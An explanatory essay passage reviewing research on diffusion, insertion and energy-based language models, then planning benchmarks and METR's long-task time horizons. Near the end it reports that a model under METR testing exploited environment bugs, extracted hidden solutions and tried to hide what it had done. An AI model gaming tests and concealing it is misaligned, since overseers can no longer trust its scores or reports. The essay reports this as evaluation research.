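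In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that standard next-token training still gave near 0% accuracy on reversed facts. Hiding words during training helped. BERT, an older model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, got 86.4% of the reversed celebrity facts right. Google's Gemma-3 4B got 45.0% after training with each passage preceded by a copy that had some words blanked out. But both models scored 0% when the name was never hidden during training, so a model apparently has to practise producing the name from the description. Even then, its internal representations of the two directions stayed far apart, as if it had learned two separate facts.

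A model can overcome the reversal curse while writing from left to right, as Gemma does. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also improved autoregressive models by training them on reversed text with names kept intact. *DiffER* (2026) finds that diffusion models remain susceptible even though they can write in any order, so another writing order isn't enough to prevent the problem.

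### Filling in blanks

A masked diffusion model learns by filling in gaps. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a real text, and the model predicts each hidden token from the visible ones on both sides. To write a text, the model:

1. starts with a row of blanks,
2. calculates the probability of each possible token at every blank, given the tokens already visible,
3. selects some of the blanks and draws a token for each, and
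4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until no blanks remain.

When the model fills several blanks in one pass, it draws each token independently of the others. Suppose a text should name either Hong Kong or San Diego, with equal probability. While both words are blank, the correct probabilities are 0.5 each for "Hong" and "San" at the first position, and 0.5 each for "Kong" and "Diego" at the second. A model that fills both blanks in one pass will write "Hong Diego" or "San Kong" half the time, even though its probabilities are correct. With two passes it never makes this mistake, because it sees the word it filled in first before choosing the other.

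The problem gets worse as more tokens depend on the same choice. If one coin toss settles ten tokens, a single pass makes all ten agree once in 512 attempts on average. Writing everything at once therefore introduces a source of incoherence that token-by-token generation doesn't have. More passes reduce this incoherence but take more time. According to *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), how many tokens a model can reliably fill in per pass remains an open problem.

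The basic method can't revise a word either, because a token stays in place once the model has filled it in. A variant that replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks could change any word later. But *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that blanks have generally worked better and that most recent models use them.

### Which blank should come first?

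A model that can generate tokens in any order is harder to train. For a ten-token text, a left-to-right model has ten predictions to learn, while a masked diffusion model has 5,120 combinations of hidden tokens and a token to predict. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) show that even for some simple kinds of text, many of these predictions are probably infeasible to compute, although one fixed order would make every step easy. They also scored ordinary text in different orders with a single trained model. Its loss was 3.17 in reading order and 3.25 in a random order, whereas a model that had learned every prediction exactly would have had the same loss in both.

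In return, the model can fill in the easiest blanks first. The table shows the share of logic puzzles that small models solved. The autoregressive models had 42 million parameters. The diffusion models had 6 million for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to match people with attributes.

| Model and order | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
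| Autoregressive, no order taught | 9.7% | not reported | 80.3% |
| Autoregressive, trained on a good order | 87.2% | 32.6% | 91.2% |
| Diffusion, random order | 6.9% | 3.6% | 76.9% |
| Diffusion, highest probability first | 18.5% | 9.4% | 98.5% |
| Diffusion, largest lead first | 89.5% | 49.9% | 98.3% |

Under the last rule, the model next fills the blank with the largest gap in probability between its top two candidates. If a blank is split evenly between 3 and 7, both have a probability of 0.5 and the gap is zero, so the model leaves it for later.

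An ordinary Sudoku has only one solution, so an exact model could fill its cells in any order, or all at once. Order still matters because some cells take much less work to infer than others. Teaching the autoregressive model a good order raised its score on the standard Sudokus from 10% to 87%, so most of the benefit on these puzzles doesn't require diffusion. An autoregressive model can follow any order if it writes pairs such as "row 5, column 3: 7" and a program puts the digits in place. However, the diffusion model found a good order without being taught one and did better on the harder puzzles.

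*Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a wider gap. Its diffusion model solved 100% of the Sudokus, and its autoregressive model solved 20.7%. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the scores were 91.5% and 45.8%. Kim, Shah and colleagues suspect that those Sudokus were easier than their own, because a diffusion model of the same size, with a similar rule for choosing which blanks to fill, scored only 18.5% on their set.

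Ye and colleagues also tested route-finding. Autoregressive models with up to 1.5 billion parameters did not learn all versions of the task from 50,000 examples, but a 6-million-parameter diffusion model did. LLaMA 7B, a larger autoregressive model already trained on ordinary text, solved every version after further training, so the diffusion model's advantage was that it learned the task with far fewer parameters.

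### Free order in mathematics and programming

Free ordering has a drawback outside puzzles. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three diffusion models on mathematics and programming problems, either letting them choose the order or making them fill in the leftmost blank each time. Free order was competitive and often better when the models had one attempt per problem, but left-to-right order solved more problems when they had many. With 1,024 attempts per problem on the programming test HumanEval, one model solved 21.3% of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order.

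Ni and colleagues' explanation is that free order lets a model put off difficult decisions. It fills in the tokens it is confident about and leaves words such as "Therefore" and "Since" for later, when the surrounding text has largely determined them. A left-to-right model has to choose at these points, so repeated attempts explore more lines of reasoning. The main comparison also used a temperature of 0.6, which can make the order matter even for an exact model.

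The researchers then used left-to-right order while training a diffusion model with reinforcement learning. The model reached 89.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and could still fill in several blanks per pass after training.

Developers are also combining the two approaches. Of the five larger diffusion models that Bertolani and colleagues compared in June 2026, three write blocks of text from left to right and use diffusion within each block, and three began as autoregressive models. The researchers describe diffusion models as increasingly competitive but credit autoregressive models with state-of-the-art performance. They also warn that results for diffusion models are hard to compare because test conditions have varied so much. The largest diffusion model in their study has 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show how well diffusion would work at the size of the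 leading chatbots.

### Inserting tokens anywhere

Another design lets a model insert each new token anywhere in the text. Like writing from right to left, this makes it easy to put a product in front of its factors. Arnon and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, an efficient system with insertion but no private state can produce some texts that no efficient system without private state can produce in any order fixed in advance.

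Their example is the output of a pseudorandom generator, which normally requires a secret seed in memory. The system uses the text itself as its memory and then disguises it. With a 128-bit seed, it works like this:

1. The system writes 128 groups of 128 random bits. Whether a group contains an odd or even number of 1s determines one bit of the seed.
2. It appends 32,768 bits generated from the seed, which it works out again from the first part of the text each time.
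3. It inserts a new random bit next to each bit of the first part, choosing at random whether to put it before or after.

A reader who sees the pair 01 in the finished text can't tell which bit is the original. A single such pair hides whether its group had an odd or even number of 1s, so the reader can't recover the seed.

Insertion has limits too. Under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, Arnon and colleagues prove that ordinary programs can efficiently produce some texts that systems with insertion but no private state cannot produce efficiently. These results also concern what the best possible system could do, not what a trained model has learned. In practice, a left-to-right model can get much the same benefit by keeping the seed in a hidden chain of thought.

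### Scoring whole outputs

LeCun proposes instead training a system to score complete outputs and search for the one with the best score. In these energy-based models, the score is called energy, and lower is better. The approach is most attractive when checking an answer is easier than writing one. Because the score covers the whole output, the search can change an early choice that turns out badly. The search can also run longer on a harder question, which addresses Kambhampati's objection about computing time. If an output must meet several requirements, developers can add a score for each.

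Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares how much computation it takes to turn scores into probabilities. With a vocabulary of ten thousand, an autoregressive model needs ten thousand scores per token, or a million for a 100-token text. An energy-based model would have to add up the scores of all 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of that length. But to compare two texts, it needs only the difference between their energies. A text with energy 3 is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as one with energy 5, whatever the total is. A search for the best text can therefore avoid the sum, but it may still take an exponentially long time. The usual way of training a model to match data does require the sum, so researchers use other methods.

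A wide search also makes mistakes in the score more dangerous. Suppose one bad answer in a million wrongly gets the best possible score. A system that compares 16 random answers will almost never find one, while a system that searches ten million almost certainly will. This isn't a problem for formal proofs, because Lean's checker reliably accepts or rejects the whole proof, but nobody has an equally reliable score for a business plan or a novel.

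There is little evidence that energy-based models write better than autoregressive ones. Miranda, who wants to develop energy-based models, considers it an open question whether they would make fewer errors than autoregressive models of the same size trained with the same data and computing power. He suggests converting existing language models into energy-based ones, since training from scratch would discard what the existing models have learned. In small experiments, Blondel and colleagues found no advantage for either kind.

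### Drafting, checking and rewriting

An autoregressive model can also use a score for the whole output. It writes a draft, a verifier scores it, and the model rewrites the parts that need changing. Miranda argues that it is therefore more useful to compare autoregressive models with and without a verifier than to compare autoregressive models with energy-based ones.

Rewriting works best when the checker can locate the mistakes. Suppose a program has 20 functions and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. A complete draft is then correct 12% of the time, and at least one of three separate drafts is correct 32% of the time. If tests show which functions are wrong and the model rewrites only those, each function has a 99.9% chance of being right after two rounds of corrections, and the whole program is correct 98% of the time. This assumes that the tests catch every mistake and that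 the model doesn't keep repeating the same one.

Repeated drafting and energy-based search both depend on a reliable score. A language model tends to produce texts to which it assigns high probability, so a few drafts may be enough. If it would write the right answer only once in a billion attempts, repeated drafting is impractical. An energy-based search could still find that answer if the energy fell steadily as the search got closer. A checker that only accepts or rejects complete answers gives no such guidance, so either system would need another way to tell which failed attempts were nearly right.

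## Have such systems carried out long projects and pursued goals?

In 2023, the best language models failed most of a set of simple planning problems, which gave critics evidence, in addition to their arguments, that such models couldn't plan. Models that write one token at a time have since solved nearly all of those problems, along with much larger ones of the same kind. It is harder to measure whether these models can also carry out long projects and pursue goals.

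### Stacking blocks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) adapted problems that researchers already used to compare planning programs. In one of these, Blocksworld, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. It can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one example, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on top of red. The shortest plan has four actions: lift yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange and place it on red. GPT-4 used six because it also moved red off blue, which was unnecessary. Its plan still counted as correct, since the checking program accepts any sequence of allowed actions that ends with the goal met.

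Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of the actions and objects with misleading words. The problems are otherwise the same, so the change makes no difference to a planning program.

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of them, and human volunteers did much better. Across all the problem types in the study, GPT-4's average success rate was only about 12%. Adding an example that tracked the blocks after each action raised its Blocksworld score only from 34.3% to 35.6%. The researchers attributed the failures partly to an inability to search through combinations of actions.

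Kambhampati and colleagues added that the models couldn't check their own work either. When GPT-4 criticized its own answers to a puzzle about colouring the points of a network, its score fell because it rejected some correct answers.

### The same problems, later models

Kambhampati's group kept testing new models on the same 600 problems. The table shows results from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) for prompts without a worked example.

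| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, unlike the other three, was trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, but it was still unreliable. It solved 37.3% of a new version of the mystery problems that used random strings for names, and 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 actions. It cost about $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

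Google's Gemini 3 Flash later scored 97% on Mystery Blocksworld without help from a planning program, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 33%, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5.4 averaged 28% over four PlanBench tests, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, so the settings or the scoring may partly explain GPT-5.4's low scores. Each score comes from three runs of 50 problems. Another language model graded the answers by comparing them with a reference plan, so it might have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference.

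*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It tested language models without tools on 360 new planning tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and used a program to check every plan. A second version of the tasks replaced all the names with random strings.

| System | Standard tasks solved | Solved with random names |
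|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's lead over the planning program was uneven. It solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, to the program's 23, but only 16 of the 45 about planetary rovers, to the program's 31. GPT-5 produced the longest valid plan, which had 1,729 actions. If each action had a 1% chance of an uncorrected mistake, a plan of that length would succeed about once in 35 million attempts.

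The models may have seen similar problems in training. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognized four of the eight kinds of task, including Sokoban, even with random names. But on the four kinds it didn't recognize, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names were random.

### The path-star puzzle again

A Blocksworld problem resembles a path-star graph, with the table as the central point and each stack as a path. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) used this resemblance to design harder tests in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. As in the original puzzle, the prompt lists the links in scrambled order.

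Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning before it answered, found the shortest possible plan for some problems that required collecting more than 100 blocks from different stacks. The planning program LAMA began to fail or produce wasteful plans at about 25 blocks. The researchers also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs with no reference to blocks or stacks. Gemini still found shortest plans for these, but it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. But overall, it solved only about 58% of the standard problems, and only 21% with a shortest plan.

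The small models in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments had to choose the first step of a route immediately, whereas Gemini could first trace the stacks in writing. Bohnet and colleagues found signs in Gemini's reasoning that it worked through the moves this way.

### What the scores rule out

Some models that produce one token at a time do not have the failures of 2023, so generating text this way can't have been the whole cause of those failures.

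This argument works only with models known to generate text autoregressively. OpenAI and Google have not published full details of how their reasoning models produce answers, and Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 might explore several chains of thought before choosing one. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 are clearer cases because their developers have published the parameters and both models generate text in the ordinary token-by-token loop. Llama solved nearly twice as many Blocksworld problems as GPT-4, and R1 solved 157 tasks in a set where GPT-3.5 solved none.

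The scores don't show which change improved the results, because later models differ from GPT-4 in size, training data, the use of reinforcement learning on outcomes and the amount of reasoning they write. Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's gains probably come from training for problems that require reasoning. Generating one token at a time might also still make planning require more computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on one task, while the planning programs typically needed seconds on a single processor core.

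Kambhampati and colleagues wrote in 2024 that prompting a model for a chain of thought, or training it on worked steps, changes the original question. They could still make the narrower criticism that a model plans poorly when it has to answer at once, but that is their earlier objection about computing time, not an objection to the output format.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) still states that standard autoregressive models fail at Blocksworld beyond a few blocks, even with chain-of-thought prompting. The studies it cites date from 2023 and 2024, and the statement fits the models in those studies but not the reasoning models that followed.

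### Tasks that take people hours

A Blocksworld plan is long, but the model knows all the rules in advance and nothing unexpected happens. METR's tests, mainly tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are closer to a project. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task. The first five figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

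| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | not given |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | not given |
| o1 | 40 minutes | not given |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The most recent figures are very uncertain because the tests contain few tasks long enough to challenge the latest models. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

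These times measure a task's difficulty, not how long an agent works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Success on such tasks is therefore evidence that an agent's later steps take account of its earlier ones.

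Models succeed reliably only on much shorter tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes.

Failures also cluster on particular tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts per task would give mixed results on 97% of the tasks. Much of GPT-5's failure was therefore due to something about the task, such as needing a skill the model lacked, rather than bad luck during an attempt.

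### Does the surrounding software supply the coherence?

A language model can't run a program or open a file by itself. METR combines each model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its interaction with its surroundings. The time horizon therefore describes the model and scaffold together. A sceptic could argue that the scaffold keeps the project coherent, while the model only suggests the next step.

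The scaffold is unlikely to explain most of the growth in time horizons. In the measurements that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, most models used the same scaffold, with slight changes for o1. Differences between models that share a scaffold must come mainly from the models. This is less clear for recent results, because METR now chooses among several scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Even a fair comparison between models doesn't show how well any of them would perform without a scaffold.

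La Malfa and colleagues tested the same models alone and in a system where language models translate a problem into a formal planning language and a planning program finds the plan. The system raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33% to 100%, but this shows little about GPT-5.4's own planning, because the planning program did the search. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% both with and without the system, so it could do the planning itself.

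In long projects, the model's contribution is harder to separate from the scaffold's. When a scaffold runs a test and adds the result to the prefix, it supplies information that the model couldn't have produced alone. The model still has to work out what a failed test means and write, token by token, what to try next. Human programmers also depend on notes and automatic tests. Success with a scaffold is therefore evidence that a token-by-token generator can direct a long project, but not that it can do so without help.

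### Work without a clear finish line

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with full instructions and can be scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when the work was scored as a whole instead of by automatic checks. The people who set the completion times also lacked an experienced employee's background knowledge, so a two-hour task might take such an employee less time.

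In 2026 METR tried a more open-ended test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Volunteers have competed since 2024 to train a small language model as quickly as possible, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs around $2,500, though it considers this figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would improve it by about 4%.

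Most of the human effort had gone into ideas that failed, so the test measures something that a coding task with a known solution doesn't. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, but many weren't very original. Research could yield little because the agents lacked good ideas, even if they kept track of their work perfectly.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks are badly misleading. Using data on how people at OpenAI and Google work with AI, he finds that the tasks it can complete there are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. At 80% success, the horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. His comparison is a reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of unsupervised office work, but it doesn't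 show why real work is harder for these systems. Missing background knowledge or unclear goals could explain this as easily as a loss of coherence.

Reports from Anthropic also suggest that people still direct most of the work. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was told research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

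### When the same model fails in different ways

An agent that loses track of its goal might act differently each time it attempts a task. To measure this, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which comes from consistently giving the same wrong answer, and variance, which comes from giving different answers on different attempts. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

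Suppose a model passes a software test with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, then

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. A model that passes half the time has an error of 0.5, of which 0.25 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 50%.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance accounted for a much larger share of the errors in the long attempts, although accuracy was similar.

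As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also used teacher forcing to train small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger transformers got closer to the target on average, but their scatter around it shrank more slowly. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

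These results support the concern that long chains of action become unpredictable. But error-incoherence compares separate attempts and doesn't measure whether any one attempt contradicts itself, which is what incoherence ordinarily means. The writer who is equally likely to accept or decline a job offer would have an error-incoherence of 50% if accepting were the right answer, even though every letter she writes is sensible.

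Error-incoherence can also rise as a model improves. For a single software test with pass rate p, it equals p(1 − p)/(1 − p), or p, so a model that passes 90% of the time has a higher error-incoherence (90%) than one that passes 10% of the time (10%). This doesn't explain why longer attempts at the same question were less consistent, since they were about as accurate as shorter ones.

Consistent failure also doesn't show that a model is pursuing the wrong goal. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on METR's mixed tasks, its error-incoherence on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours would be only about 17%. The figure would be this low because most of its failures came on tasks it never completed, and the simplest explanation for those failures is that it couldn't do the tasks.

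The study also doesn't compare autoregressive models with other kinds, so it can't show that writing one token at a time causes the variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Averaging eight answers cut the variance to about an eighth, as expected, but an agent that has already acted in the world often can't go back and try again.

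### What pursuing a goal would look like

An agent that pursues a goal should keep working towards it over many steps, try another method when one is blocked, and stop when it has succeeded or cannot succeed. A fluent plan alone doesn't show that a system does any of this. Some of PlanBench's lesser-known tests come closer to testing for this behavior. In one, the model must make a new plan after an unexpected change partway through, and in another, it must recognize the same goal in different words.

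Early reasoning models were poor at identifying unsolvable problems. Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 Blocksworld problems so that no plan could achieve the goal. The o1-preview model identified 27% of them as unsolvable and wrote a complete but impossible plan for 54%.

Long debugging tasks require persistence and changes of method, so the rise in time horizons is evidence that agents have become better at both. METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol provides a less welcome example. The Decoder reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scores the cheating, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

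Cheating of this kind makes the model a poor test subject, but it appears goal-directed. The model found unintended ways to get a good score, and its attempts to hide them served the same goal. However, training could have produced these tricks as habits without giving the model a general ability to pursue a score by whatever means work. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to block the familiar tricks and see whether the model finds new ones.

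In all these tests, the goal came from the task and lasted only as long as the task did. There is less evidence that models hold stable goals of their own. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time.
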